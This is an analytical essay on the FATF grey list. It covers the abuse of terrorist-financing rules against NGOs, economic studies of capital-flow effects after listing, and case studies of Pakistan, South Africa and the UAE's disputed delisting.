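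FATF put Uganda on its grey list in February 2020. That December, weeks before a presidential election, the authorities froze the bank accounts of several civil society groups, including the Uganda National NGO Forum and the Uganda Women's Network, over alleged terrorist financing. They released the money after the vote. Also in December 2020, Turkey's parliament passed a law that let the interior ministry suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges. The government presented the law as a response to FATF, but Amnesty International accused the government of exploiting FATF's evaluation to target civil society. FATF still grey-listed Turkey in October 2021.

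Nicaragua is the hardest case to defend. Its government closed well over a thousand non-profit organisations while the country was on the grey list. In 2022 FATF said it was concerned that Nicaragua was misapplying the standards to suppress non-profits, but it removed the country from the list that October.

FATF has tried to make such abuse harder to justify. In 2016 it dropped its description of non-profits as "particularly vulnerable" to terrorists. It began a project on the unintended consequences of its standards in 2021, and in 2023 it rewrote the relevant Recommendation to require that measures be focused and proportionate and not disrupt legitimate charity work. It still asks governments to look for risks in the sector. When FATF grey-listed Iraq in June 2026, the tasks it set included better understanding terrorist financing risks among non-profits, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's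 *Terrorist Financing Developments You Shouldn't Miss from FATF*.

These governments might have found other pretexts, and several had harassed critics long before FATF listed them. But a list that rewards governments for adopting new powers needs some check on how they use those powers. FATF removed Nicaragua from the list despite its own objections.

### The evaluation round that began in 2024

FATF designed its current round of evaluations partly to deal with ceremonial compliance. Evaluators now give more weight to results and focus on the areas where a country's risks are greatest. FATF also visits countries more often, so a government has less time to let a new system lapse.

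The biggest change may be in what happens after an evaluation. Under the old system, a country could improve some of its ratings between evaluations by changing its laws, but not its effectiveness ratings. Now the relevant countries get a Roadmap of Key Recommended Actions with a deadline (FATF, 2026). The actions are meant to make a country's system more effective, so passing another law will not necessarily be enough. FATF adopted the evaluations of Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026, and those of Canada and Turkey in June.

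FATF has published ratings under the new method only since 2025. Its *Consolidated assessment ratings* lists them in a separate table. The new ratings measure countries against updated standards, so they can't simply be compared with the older figures. It is too early to say whether the gap between law and practice is closing.

Results are also harder to judge than laws. Evaluators can check fairly easily whether a law exists, but Morse notes that there is no agreement on what an effective one looks like. In Morse's theory, banks trust the list because FATF applies clear thresholds. The more a listing depends on judgment, the more easily a government can dispute it. A country that once passed laws for show could instead bring easy prosecutions to improve its numbers.

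## The grey list and capital flight

Morse's explanation of why listed countries reform depends on foreign banks and investors pulling back after a listing. Studies of whether they do have found anything from no detectable change to a loss of capital on the scale of a financial crisis. The disagreement is partly about statistics, but the studies also measure different things over different periods, so some conflict less than they seem to.

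All of them face the same difficulty, which is that FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions put investors off anyway. Many listings also came while the world was still recovering from the financial crisis. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) gives the date of every listing since 2000, and more than 20 of them fall in February 2010. FATF listed Greece that month, shortly before its lenders lost confidence in it for reasons that had little to do with money laundering.

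### Why a bank would drop a country

Banks move money across borders through correspondent accounts, which they hold with one another. A bank in Nepal, for example, typically needs an account with a bank in New York to make dollar payments. De-risking often means closing these accounts.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) describes the New York bank's choice as a trade-off between the cost of checking a customer and the risk of a fine. When FATF lists the customer's country, that risk rises however much checking the bank does, so the bank has to check more, and some accounts are no longer worth keeping. One British bank estimated that enhanced checks added between £7,000 and £20,000 to the cost of a correspondent account that normally cost no more than £2,400 to maintain. A small bank in a poor country may never bring in enough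 business to cover that.

Fines also rose sharply in these years. American regulators imposed $15 billion in fines in 2014, although $8.9 billion of that was against one French bank, BNP Paribas, for breaking sanctions on Iran. In a survey of 298 banks the same year, nearly a third said they had ended relationships because of the cost of compliance.

It is less clear that closed accounts mean less money moving across borders. According to the Bank for International Settlements, correspondent relationships fell by 22% between 2011 and 2019, while the number of payments rose by 45% and their value by 22%. Vanuatu, which spent over two years of that period on the grey list, lost more than half of its foreign counterparties, yet the value of its payments rose by 65%. Payments can be rerouted through the remaining banks, though this may be slower and more expensive, and it leaves a small country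 dependent on very few banks. FATF has also pointed out that banks close accounts for commercial reasons, such as low profits.

### Fewer payments in, no fewer out

Collin and his co-authors studied payments using data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They matched monthly counts of customer payments between every pair of connected countries, from 2004 to mid-2014, with the dates on which FATF listed countries.

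After a country was listed, the number of payments it received fell by 7–10%, while the number it sent did not change consistently. This looks like foreign banks becoming reluctant to send money in, rather than local people rushing to get money out.

The data measure the number of payments, not their value, so a $50 remittance counts the same as a $50 million loan. A 10% fall could mean that many migrants can't send money home while the total value barely changes, or that few migrants are affected while the total value drops sharply. Collin and colleagues found only limited evidence of an effect on trade or other flows.

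They found that payments from countries with weak controls of their own were more likely to fall. This is awkward for the theory of market enforcement, because if banks withdraw out of fear of their regulators, payments should fall most from countries with strict regulators. Banks in countries with weak controls may feel that they are already under suspicion and want to avoid another risky connection, but that is only a guess.

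### Two large estimates

Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* measures bank debt instead of payments. It uses quarterly BIS figures for 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, which are roughly what a country owes to banks abroad. In a model of the logarithm of these liabilities, the coefficient on listing was −0.157, which means a listed country owed about 14% less than it otherwise would have (e^(−0.157) ≈ 0.855). This is a large effect, since the median country's liabilities fell by about 10% during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

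In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) found an even larger effect. They studied all foreign capital entering 81 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. FATF had listed 28 of these countries.

Their main problem was choosing what to control for. Interest rates, oil prices, credit ratings and much else affect capital flows, and a researcher who can pick freely among them can get almost any answer. Kida and Paetzold began with 2,842 candidate variables and let a method called lasso choose. Ordinary regression looks for the coefficients β that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Lasso adds a charge for every coefficient that isn't zero, and minimises

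(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ′β)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

where y is the outcome, x the candidate variables and λ the size of the charge. Most coefficients shrink to zero, and the variables that really help to predict the outcome survive. Kida and Paetzold ran lasso once to find what predicts capital flows and again to find what predicts being listed. They then put every variable that survived either round into an ordinary regression, so that anything closely related to both would be taken into account.

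They estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP. By type, the falls were:

- **Foreign direct investment** (buying or building businesses): 3.0% of GDP
- **Portfolio investment** (shares and bonds): 2.9%
- **Other investment** (mostly loans and trade credit): 3.6%, with bank lending accounting for about 2.0%

The parts add up to more than 7.6% because the two economists estimated each one separately. GDP here means the GDP of a single quarter, so the loss is a quarter of what it would be if the percentages referred to annual GDP.

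Even so, only a quarter of the emerging economies in their data had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis, which is reason for some suspicion. Kida and Paetzold compared the period from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it with calmer times. For the countries FATF listed in February 2010, that period starts in the middle of 2009. The candidate variables allow the effect of the crisis to differ between countries, for example with their credit ratings, but they may not capture everything that was going wrong in a country such as Greece, which was in the initial sample.

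The estimate also falls to 4.8% when the window narrows to one quarter on either side of the listing, and rises to 8.2% when it widens to four. Investors may have seen the listing coming and acted early, or the wider windows may include the effects of other problems. Quarters around a listing made up only 0.7% of the data. To test whether this affected the result, the researchers added artificial observations modelled on the real ones. The result held, but the artificial observations add no information about countries beyond the original 28.

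### Ten listed countries out of 47

In 2024 Case-Ruchala and Nance published a reanalysis of Morse's 14% figure. They noticed that many countries did not report all the data Morse had used as controls, such as government debt and the money supply. Statistical software normally drops any row with a gap in it. This had cut the sample from 3,288 country-quarters to 656, and the number of listed countries in it from 47 to ten.

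They first removed the controls and reran the regression on the same 656 rows. The coefficient hardly changed, moving from −0.157 to −0.148. Without the controls, they could include the countries with gaps in the control data. On this fuller sample of 2,680 observations, which covered all 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF never listed, the coefficient was −0.029. This implies a fall of less than 3%, which was not statistically significant. When they restored the controls and filled the gaps with estimated values, the coefficient became slightly positive.

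FATF lists countries at different times, which can distort the usual regression. It compares newly listed countries partly with countries already on the list, whose own flows may still be changing because of it. Case-Ruchala and Nance used a newer method that compares each batch of listed countries only with those that have never been listed. In data from 2000 to 2020, they found no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

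The simple regression on the full sample is fairly precise, and its margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 6%. The newer method is more trustworthy in principle but much less precise. Its range for bank liabilities runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, and Morse's estimate of a 14% fall is well within that range. The reanalysis therefore gives good reason to doubt that the typical listed country loses 14% of its foreign bank lending, but much weaker reason to think that listed countries lose nothing. It does not address Morse's separate finding that listed countries pass laws faster.

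### The rational myth

Case-Ruchala and Nance then asked why banks might ignore the list. They interviewed a few people who work in or for bank compliance, and drew on other researchers' interviews. One compliance officer described 35 pages of list titles, about twelve to a page. Banks also buy information on individual customers from specialist firms, one of which sells profiles of more than five million people and companies. Knowing that a customer is from a grey-listed country adds little to all this. A standard questionnaire that large international banks use to vet other banks has 107 questions, none of them about FATF's lists.

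Half a dozen interviews, all with people in rich countries or at global firms, can't establish how banks in general behave. They are also hard to reconcile with Morse's evidence that country risk is a main input to banks' risk models. Both could be true if FATF's list is one part of a country score, and that score matters little once a bank knows who the customer is.

Governments work hard to get off the list, which is strange if banks mostly ignore it. Case-Ruchala and Nance explain this as a "rational myth", a term from the sociology of organisations for a procedure that looks so technical and orderly that people assume it works without checking. FATF has a long assessment manual, trained assessors and a timetable, so finance ministers conclude that a bad result must be expensive, and they reform to avoid one. Other governments take these reforms as evidence that the threat is real.

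They compare this with OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, which other governments treat as if it could set the world oil price, despite evidence that it can't.

The word "myth" may be a little strong. A small chance of losing the country's main dollar correspondent bank would worry anyone responsible for paying for its fuel imports, even if they doubted that the average listed country suffers. And, as in Sharman's account of stigma, quick reform could keep the average harm small even where the threat was serious.

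### The 2026 estimates

Lagarda and Verastegui, economists at the Inter-American Development Bank, knew of both the IMF paper and the reanalysis. They used data on the value of payments between banks from 2010 to 2017, on capital flows from 2000 to 2024, and on foreign exchange transactions. The main dataset covers 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had listed.

They also used three methods. The first was the same double lasso as in the IMF paper, but with a separate control for every quarter, which removes the effect of anything that hit all countries at once. The second replaced lasso with random forests, which average many decision trees and can pick up relationships that aren't straight lines. Both measure the average change in the few quarters around a listing. The third, regression discontinuity in time, compares each country with itself just before and after FATF publishes the list. It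 fits one trend line to the year before and another to the year after, and measures the jump between them.

The main results, as a percentage of quarterly GDP, were:

| | Bank inflows | Capital inflows | Capital outflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average around listing (lasso) | −2.1 | −2.6 | +1.9 |
| Average around listing (random forests) | −1.8 | −2.3 | +1.8 |
| Jump when FATF publishes the list | −1.3 | −1.4 | +1.2 |
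| Jump at delisting | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.8 |

The falls in inflows are at most about a third of the IMF's figure, but they appear with every method. To check the third method, the researchers reassigned the listings to other FATF meetings 500 times and measured the jumps again. The jumps for the reassigned dates clustered around zero, far from the real ones.

One reason for caution is that neither bank nor capital inflows showed a significant fall without economic controls, and the effect grew as the researchers added them. This is a concern given what happened to Morse's result. The researchers partly addressed it by rerunning everything on a common set of countries and quarters, which gave similar figures. Another reason is that the study counts the countries on the first blacklist of 2000 and 2001 as grey-listed, although governments backed that list with compulsory extra checks and, in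 Nauru's case, sanctions. The banking data avoid this problem because they start in 2010, and they show a fall of similar size.

The working paper's tables also contain inconsistencies. They report 12,846 observations for capital inflows, although 86 countries over 25 years could supply only 8,600. Some significance levels don't match the standard errors printed beneath them. These may be reporting errors, but somebody should reanalyse this paper too before governments rely on its exact figures.

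### From a percentage to money

In an economy with a GDP of $400 billion a year, or about $100 billion a quarter, a fall in inflows of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP means $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion less foreign money arriving each quarter. Under the IMF estimate, the loss would be $7.6 billion.

Lagarda and Verastegui also give annual figures, and these need care. Their random-forest estimate for capital inflows is 2.27% of quarterly GDP, which they convert to 0.52% of annual GDP. For the economy above, that would be about $2.1 billion a year. But they get this number by multiplying the quarterly effect by the share of GDP that fell in listed quarters:

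2.27% × 0.229 = 0.52%

It averages over all the years in the data, including years when a country was not on the list. A country that lost 2.27% of GDP in each of four quarters on the list would lose 2.27% of its annual GDP, or about $9.1 billion. The true loss for a year on the list depends on how long the fall lasts, which the estimates around the listing date don't show.

The $9 billion is a fall in the foreign money available to pay for the country's investment and imports, not a fall in its GDP. The country therefore has to borrow elsewhere, run down its reserves or do without.

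The studies may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose the same economy owes $80 billion to foreign banks. By Kida and Paetzold's estimate, it would lose bank lending worth 2.0% of quarterly GDP, or $2 billion, in a quarter. If lending then returned to normal, the debt would be 2.5% lower than otherwise. Case-Ruchala and Nance found a drop of about that size, which they could not distinguish from zero. If the loss continued for a year, the debt would be 10% lower, and they should have detected that in their full-sample regression. Most of the evidence is therefore compatible with a short, sharp dip, but it is much harder to reconcile with a loss that lasts for a country's whole time on the list.

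### Which countries lose most

Poorer countries seem to be hit harder. Using a random-forest method, Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that bank inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 0.9% in advanced ones, though the estimate for advanced economies was not statistically significant. A plausible reason is that many banks compete to serve a rich country, while a poor one may depend on a handful of foreign correspondent banks. Countries that trade more and have fewer restrictions on capital also lost more.

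Stebunovs (2025) found in *Clean Money, High Costs?* that money laundering risk raised the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies, where enforcement is strong, than in developing ones. This looks like the opposite pattern, but the result concerns prices and risk in general, not what happens after a country is listed. Banks might charge risky customers more in rich countries and turn them away in poor ones.

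The effect also starts before FATF publishes anything. When Lagarda and Verastegui dated the event to the first public announcement rather than the listing, the fall in bank inflows was 1.55% of quarterly GDP instead of 1.25%. Bankers have plenty of warning; Monaco's assessors, for example, finished their visit more than two years before FATF listed it. Lagarda and Verastegui think inflows drop further on publication because many banks' automated systems update their country ratings only when the official list changes.

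### Is it flight?

Capital flight usually means people rushing to move their money out of a country. The evidence that grey-listing leads to this is weaker than the evidence that it reduces inflows. Collin and his co-authors found no consistent change in payments sent from listed countries. Kida and Paetzold found that outflows surged a few quarters before a listing and then dropped by about 3% of GDP when it came, which suggests that some well-informed residents moved their money early. Some of Case-Ruchala and Nance's regressions showed portfolio outflows falling after a listing, and others showed no change.

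Lagarda and Verastegui find that capital outflows rise by up to 1.9% of quarterly GDP. They point out that this can include repayments of foreign loans that the country could not renew, which are not really capital flight. Their figures for bank outflows are inconsistent. The text describes a rise of about 0.6% when FATF publishes the list, but the detailed tables show a fall of nearly 0.7%.

More accurately, foreigners stop sending money. Some may still arrive through channels these datasets don't capture, such as informal transfer networks or cryptocurrency. Kida and Paetzold checked the part of the balance of payments that statisticians can't account for, where hidden flows tend to show up. It rose slightly after listings, but not by enough to explain the fall in inflows.

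### What comes back after delisting

Lagarda and Verastegui report that countries recover only 40–70% of the lost inflows when FATF removes them from the list. They attribute this to banks, which can close a correspondent account quickly but must repeat all the checks to open one, for a customer who may still not be very profitable.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the range implies. Capital inflows rebounded by 0.86% of quarterly GDP, with a standard error of 0.39. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 0.1% to 1.6%, which is anything from almost no recovery to a complete one.

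The comparison also assumes that inflows stayed down while the country was on the list, but in Kida and Paetzold's data they fell sharply and then bounced back within a few quarters. If a country has already recovered half of its loss before delisting, a 60% jump on delisting would more than make up the rest. To find out whether a country ends up worse off, researchers would need to compare its inflows well before listing with its inflows well after delisting, rather than the changes at the two dates.

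An incomplete recovery would not always be bad news, because some of the missing money may have been dirty, and the reforms were meant to keep it out. Lagarda and Verastegui can't separate legal from illegal flows, though they argue that losses this large must fall partly on legitimate business. Reform can also attract money, so a country that leaves the list with better laws may appeal more to investors than it did before listing. Fracassi and colleagues studied countries after FATF evaluations, whether or not a listing followed. They found that stronger policies cut trade between pairs of countries by 4%, mainly in goods that launderers favor, but raised foreign direct investment by 8%.

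### If belief does the work

Grey-listing most likely causes a modest fall in money coming in, which is worse for poorer and more open economies and probably fades within a year or so. Many ministers fear a much larger fall. If the effect is this small, fear accounts for much of the reform that followed the grey list.

This would change the first of the four conditions for a list that works, because a listed government would only have to expect harm, even if none followed. In one way that is the best kind of penalty, since the country reforms and migrants can still send money home. But it encourages governments to do only enough to satisfy FATF and get off the list, which fits the record of laws that nobody enforces.

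The grey list's penalty has lasted surprisingly well, even though it exists mainly in people's minds and should wear off as governments learn that it is mild. Ministers can't tell how much of any lost investment the listing caused, and if their country loses none, they can credit prompt reform. The local banking association is unlikely to correct them because it wants the government to act.

Governments are much less likely to make this kind of mistake about chip controls. A country that Washington has put in a low tier can count the chips that arrive and see what its data centres pay to rent compute abroad. Before the rules take effect, an exaggerated fear of losing access might still push a government to reform. After a year or two under the rules, it will know fairly well how much its tier harms it.

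## Pakistan and South Africa: two ways off the grey list

Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022, and South Africa from February 2023 to October 2025. Both finished everything FATF asked of them. Pakistan's ministers spent much of the time accusing India of rigging the process, while South Africa's government mostly blamed its own institutions.

### Pakistan's 34 items

FATF began issuing public warnings about Pakistan in 2008 and removed it from the grey list in February 2015, citing "significant progress", according to RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*. Three years later, FATF put Pakistan back on the list. Repeat listings are not unusual. Insight Threat Intelligence notes that some of the 87 countries FATF had listed by June 2025 had been on the list several times, and that Bolivia had just returned after a first listing in 2011.

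The 2018 action plan had 27 items, mostly about terrorist financing. According to the Basel Institute on Governance, it covered eight groups, including al-Qaeda, the Afghan Taliban, and two that mainly attack India, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. Pakistan's army had long tolerated some of these groups and, by most outside accounts, helped them, so to carry out the plan, the state had to act against its own security policy.

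By October 2019 all of Pakistan's deadlines had passed, and it had largely completed only five items. FATF told it to finish by February 2020 or face a call for banks everywhere to give special attention to business with Pakistan, a step towards the blacklist. It had largely completed 14 items by that February and 21 by October 2020. Some of that work must have begun before the warning, but the jump fits the pattern in Thailand and the Philippines, where laws also came after FATF threatened something worse. The pandemic also helped by giving Pakistan extra time, as FATF paused its reviews for part of 2020.

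Parliament passed most of the missing laws that year. They made it easier to freeze the assets of people under UN sanctions, let Pakistan exchange evidence with foreign courts, and put religious endowments in the capital under closer supervision. The opposition controlled the Senate and voted down several of the bills. Imran Khan, then prime minister, accused its leaders of blocking the bills to escape corruption cases. In September the government passed the last three in a joint sitting of both houses, where it had enough votes. Pakistan's next action plan called for amending at least one of the year's laws, the Mutual Legal Assistance Act of 2020, according to the Press Information Department (2021).

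Prosecutions took longer. In February 2020, days before a FATF plenary, a court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing. India and the United States hold Saeed responsible for the 2008 Mumbai attacks, which killed 166 people. Pakistan had detained and freed him several times before his conviction. More convictions followed, but one item was still open in June 2021. Pakistan had to show that its investigations and prosecutions reached "senior leaders and commanders" of groups under UN sanctions, as Geo News' *FATF lauds Pakistan's progress on countering terrorism financing* reports.

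### A second plan

At the same June 2021 meeting, when Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items in its existing plan, FATF gave it another. Marcus Pleyer, then FATF's president, said the new plan came from a separate process, according to Dawn's *Pakistan to remain on FATF grey list*. The Asia Pacific Group (APG), FATF's regional body, had evaluated Pakistan in 2019 and found serious problems throughout its system. Press reports differed on whether the new plan had six points or seven, but it must have had seven, because FATF (2022) counts 34 items across the two plans.

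Many analysts in Pakistan said FATF had moved the goalposts, Dawn reported. FATF's procedures allowed both plans, but a government that has spent three years telling voters and parliament that the country must complete 27 items to get off the list will find a second plan hard to explain. The APG added to the confusion the same month by raising Pakistan's ratings on 21 of the 40 Recommendations, which left it compliant or largely compliant with 31 of them, according to Dawn.

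The second plan, on money laundering, went faster. Hammad Azhar, the minister in charge, called money laundering easier to address than terrorist financing. He set a 12-month target, Daily Times reported, and Pakistan met it. In June 2022 FATF found both plans substantially complete, and after a visit it removed Pakistan on 21 October, 52 months after listing it.

### What India did

Pakistan's ministers had long said that India was behind the listing. In June 2021 the foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, said there was "no justification" for keeping Pakistan on the list and that India wanted to use FATF for "political purposes", according to Profit (2021), a Pakistani business magazine. Less than a month later, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, appeared to confirm India's role when he told a training session for members of the ruling party, "Due to us, Pakistan is under the lens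 of FATF" (Newsweek Pakistan).

Pakistan's Foreign Office called this a confession. It also asked FATF to examine whether India was fit to remain co-chair of the Joint Group that reviewed Pakistan's progress, according to The Express Tribune's *FO urges FATF to look into Jaishankar's confession to politicising global forum* (2021). India has been a FATF member since 2010. Pakistan belongs only to the regional body, so it could send a delegation to the plenary but had no part in the decision.

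Jaishankar was probably claiming too much. FATF decides by consensus, and India was not the only country pressing Pakistan. ISAS (2018), a paper from a South Asia institute in Singapore, cites a news story pointing out that FATF's president at the time was a US Treasury official whose office was already pressing Pakistan over militant funding. India also failed to stop Pakistan from leaving the list in 2022. And the central demand was reasonable whoever pushed for it, because the UN Security Council had already imposed sanctions on these groups.

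India most likely influenced which country FATF pursued and how strictly it judged the results, though this is hard to prove because the meetings are private. The minister's remark was enough to convince Pakistan's public, and FATF lost credibility that more procedure could not easily restore.

Pakistani politicians described the list in ways that served their own interests. Qureshi said in 2019 that being on it could cost Pakistan $10 billion a year, while Azhar later told reporters that it would bring no sanctions. After Pakistan was removed, the army, Khan's party and the coalition that had replaced it in government all took credit. Pakistan's embassy in Paris announced that FATF had "whitelisted" the country, although FATF has no white list.

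### What the list cost Pakistan

The best-known estimate comes from a 2021 paper by economist Naafey Sardar for Tabadlab, an Islamabad think tank. Sardar put the loss at $38 billion of GDP between 2008 and 2019, over several spells of FATF listing. That is about $3 billion a year, or roughly 1% of GDP. Qureshi's figure is three times as high, and no published calculations support it.

Even the lower figure is uncertain. In those years Pakistan went through the floods of 2010, chronic power cuts, the worst of the Taliban insurgency and three balance-of-payments crises that ended in IMF loans. The crises of 2008 and 2018 both fell close to FATF's actions, so a study of a single country has little chance of separating their effects from those of FATF's actions.

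Some evidence from Pakistan's time on the list also counts against a large loss. Pakistan sold $2.5 billion of bonds to foreign investors in 2021. Remittances from workers abroad rose from about $20 billion in the year before the listing took effect to more than $31 billion in 2021–22. The pandemic explains part of that rise, because it kept workers from flying home with cash. FATF may even have helped, since the reforms included a crackdown on informal money dealers, which would have pushed transfers into banks. Leaving the list brought no visible relief, and within months Pakistan was close to default. None of this rules out moderate harm, such as more expensive trade finance or slower payments.

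### The campaign to list Pakistan again

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants based in Pakistan, bombed sites there in May, and began lobbying FATF to return Pakistan to the grey list. FATF condemned the attack but did not relist Pakistan. That October its president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, warned that leaving the list does not make a country "bulletproof".

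India's position in FATF has since become stronger. In June 2026 FATF approved Vivek Aggarwal, an Indian official, as its next vice president, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). India's foreign ministry called it a "major win for India", and within a day an opposition politician, Asaduddin Owaisi, urged the government to get Pakistan listed again, as Business Today's *Put Pakistan back on the FATF grey list* (2026) reports. Later that month India's ambassador to the UN defended FATF's work as "technical, evidence-based", according to Prokerala's *India backs FATF, rebuts Pakistan's attacks on anti-terror financing body* (2026). That description is hard to reconcile with what Jaishankar told the party in 2021.

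The evidence on whether the reforms have lasted comes largely from India. *India to corner Pakistan at FATF with evidence of terrorists roaming freely* (Nanjappa, 2026) quotes unnamed officials who say that Lashkar-e-Taiba's leaders now appear in public through a political party that serves as a front. Before the October plenary, India focused on Masood Azhar, the head of Jaish-e-Mohammed. Pakistan had said for years that Azhar was in Afghanistan, but a Taliban spokesman denied it in September, according to *India to sharpen offensive against Pak at FATF* (Nanjappa, 2026). Pakistan has raised the bounty on Azhar, which India dismisses as a show. Indian officials have an obvious interest in making these claims, but Pakistan has never tried Azhar, and its first plan stalled on that point.

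FATF left Pakistan off the list at all three plenaries of 2026, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by the Finnish regulator FIN-FSA. FATF's new president, Giles Thomson, said in October that Pakistan was taking measures and that the APG would be evaluating it, according to Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026). Pakistan expects that assessment in 2027, and ten units of its Federal Investigation Agency are collecting evidence for it, according to Samaa TV's *Pakistan begins preparations for FATF 2027 report*. The prospect of another listing has therefore kept officials at work four years after the last one ended, though compiling a performance report is not the same as prosecuting militants.

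### South Africa's 22 items

In South Africa's 2021 evaluation, assessors rated the country non-compliant or partially compliant on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, the minimum for referral, and found its effectiveness low or moderate on all eleven outcomes. South Africa rarely prosecuted complex money laundering or terrorist financing, and its authorities struggled to find out who really owned companies.

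South Africa's parliament passed two large amending laws in December 2022, too late to prevent the country's listing on 24 February 2023. Since most of the laws were now in place, the 22-item action plan that followed mostly required the country to show results, such as more investigations, confiscations and requests to other countries for help.

The National Treasury, South Africa's finance ministry, coordinated the work, and the prosecution service, the State Security Agency and the police unit for serious crime did much of it. South Africa had completed 16 of the 22 items by October 2024, 20 by February 2025 and all of them by June. The last two, on investigating and prosecuting serious money laundering and terrorist financing, were "often considered to be the most difficult", according to the National Treasury's *Treasury on FATF greylisting progress* (2025). FATF's team visited in July,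 and on 24 October FATF removed South Africa, Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria from the grey list.

South Africa's government rarely complained about FATF in public. *South Africa's exit from the FATF grey list* (2025), a statement from the tax service, SARS, attributes the listing to "systemic weaknesses aggravated during the era of state capture". South Africans use the term "state capture" for the years under President Jacob Zuma when business allies gained control of public agencies and contracts, which harmed SARS and other agencies. After the July visit, two deputy ministers thanked the reviewers for a "collegial" relationship, according to National Treasury's *Treasury on FATF Africa Joint Group on-site assessment visit of South Africa* (2025).

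This candour was fairly easy politically. Cyril Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018 promising to clean up, so admitting the failures mostly meant blaming his predecessor, and FATF's list gave the Treasury a deadline for reforms it already wanted. South Africa is also a FATF member, and no hostile neighbour was claiming credit for its listing.

### What markets did

The rand fell slightly on the day South Africa was listed and barely moved on the day it was removed. Both moves were within the currency's usual range, and investors had expected both decisions. The United States also published inflation figures on each of those days, and such figures affect the rand, so FATF's effect would be hard to isolate even with a careful study of daily prices.

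In 2022, before South Africa was grey-listed, the Johannesburg research firm Intellidex estimated that a listing would cost less than 1% of GDP if the government responded quickly, and up to 3% if it didn't. The government did respond fairly quickly, so the lower figure is the relevant one, but nobody has shown that even this loss occurred. In 2023 the country had its worst power cuts on record, which would have hidden an effect of that size.

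*Widespread relief expressed as South Africa removed from FATF grey list* (Parker, 2025) reports that banks and business groups were relieved by the removal. Three weeks later the rating agency S&P gave South Africa its first upgrade in nearly two decades, but attributed the upgrade to growth, public finances and the recovery of the state power company. The next evaluation is due in 2026–2027, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) warns that South Africa will need consistent enforcement to avoid another listing.

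### Checklists and grievances

In both countries the action plan turned a vague accusation into a list of tasks that officials could assign to specific agencies, and reviews three times a year showed which agencies had fallen behind. Someone with authority also had to press the agencies to act. In South Africa this was the Treasury, while Pakistan relied on a national committee under a minister and, from 2019, a cell at army headquarters that coordinated the civilian departments. The army probably mattered more than the committee, because no civilian ministry could have moved against the militants without the army's consent.

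Prosecutions came last in both countries, although Pakistan faced a far greater threat. Convictions require trained investigators, independent courts and, in Pakistan's case, a decision to give up useful allies. South Africa completed its 22 items in 32 months and Pakistan completed its 34 in 52, almost the same pace, but Pakistan received its second plan only when it had nearly finished the first.

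FATF could have addressed two sources of resentment in Pakistan. It could have merged the two plans, or at least announced the second much earlier, and it could have kept India from co-chairing the group that reviewed Pakistan, its rival. A country in a low chip tier may have more to complain about, since a single foreign government sets its terms and it has no agreed list of reforms to complete.

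## The United Arab Emirates and disputed delistings

When FATF removed the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from its grey list in February 2024, after just under two years, critics said the decision was political, as Pakistan's ministers had said of their own country's continued listing. The UAE is rich and has powerful allies. If lobbying shortened its stay, other listed governments might conclude that diplomacy works better than reform.

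### How the Emirates got off the list

FATF grey-listed the UAE in March 2022, two years after evaluating it. The action plan had 15 items, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE successfully completes FATF recommendations*. Most required results rather than new laws. FATF wanted more requests to other countries for evidence, more money laundering prosecutions, a stronger financial intelligence unit, and penalties for firms that broke the rules, including businesses outside banking such as estate agents and gold dealers.

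The government could soon point to activity in most of these areas. It imposed fines of almost $68 million in the first ten months of 2023, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *UAE Poised to Exit Watchdog’s Dirty Money List After Reform Push*. It handed over Sanjay Shah, a hedge fund trader whom Denmark accused of a $1.3 billion fraud. It also arrested Atul and Rajesh Gupta, two businessmen wanted in South Africa over corruption in the Zuma years, but a UAE court refused to extradite them. By its own count, the UAE sent 119 requests for legal help abroad in the first half of 2023 and answered 64% of the 202 it received, according to Bloomberg's *UAE Push to Exit Global Watchdog’s Dirty-Money List Gathers Pace*.

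Marcena Hunter of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, told Bloomberg that this "isn't simply a window-dressing exercise", though some people in the country could still undermine it.

The UAE made this effort even though the listing did it little visible harm. In 2022 it had the largest net inflow of millionaires of any country, according to Middle East Eye's *US and EU allies push to get UAE off financial grey list*. Many of the new arrivals were Russians looking for somewhere to keep their money after the invasion of Ukraine. Foreign banks with large offices in Dubai did face higher compliance costs, and some took part in the talks about delisting.

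### The governments behind the removal

The UAE is not a FATF member, so it needed other governments to argue for it. According to a 2023 Politico report relayed by Middle East Eye, experts in FATF's review group doubted the reliability of the information the UAE supplied. Representatives of the United States, Germany, Italy and Greece reportedly refused to address the issue. Michiel Vervloet, a Belgian on the panel, objected to a push to speed up the removal without tangible progress, but the others dismissed the objection. The group's co-chair, an Italian central banker, then planned to schedule the visit that precedes a removal.

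By that October, delegates from at least three members that had supported the listing were saying that the UAE could come off the list in February, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg. Emirati officials had been visiting important member states, including the United States and Switzerland.

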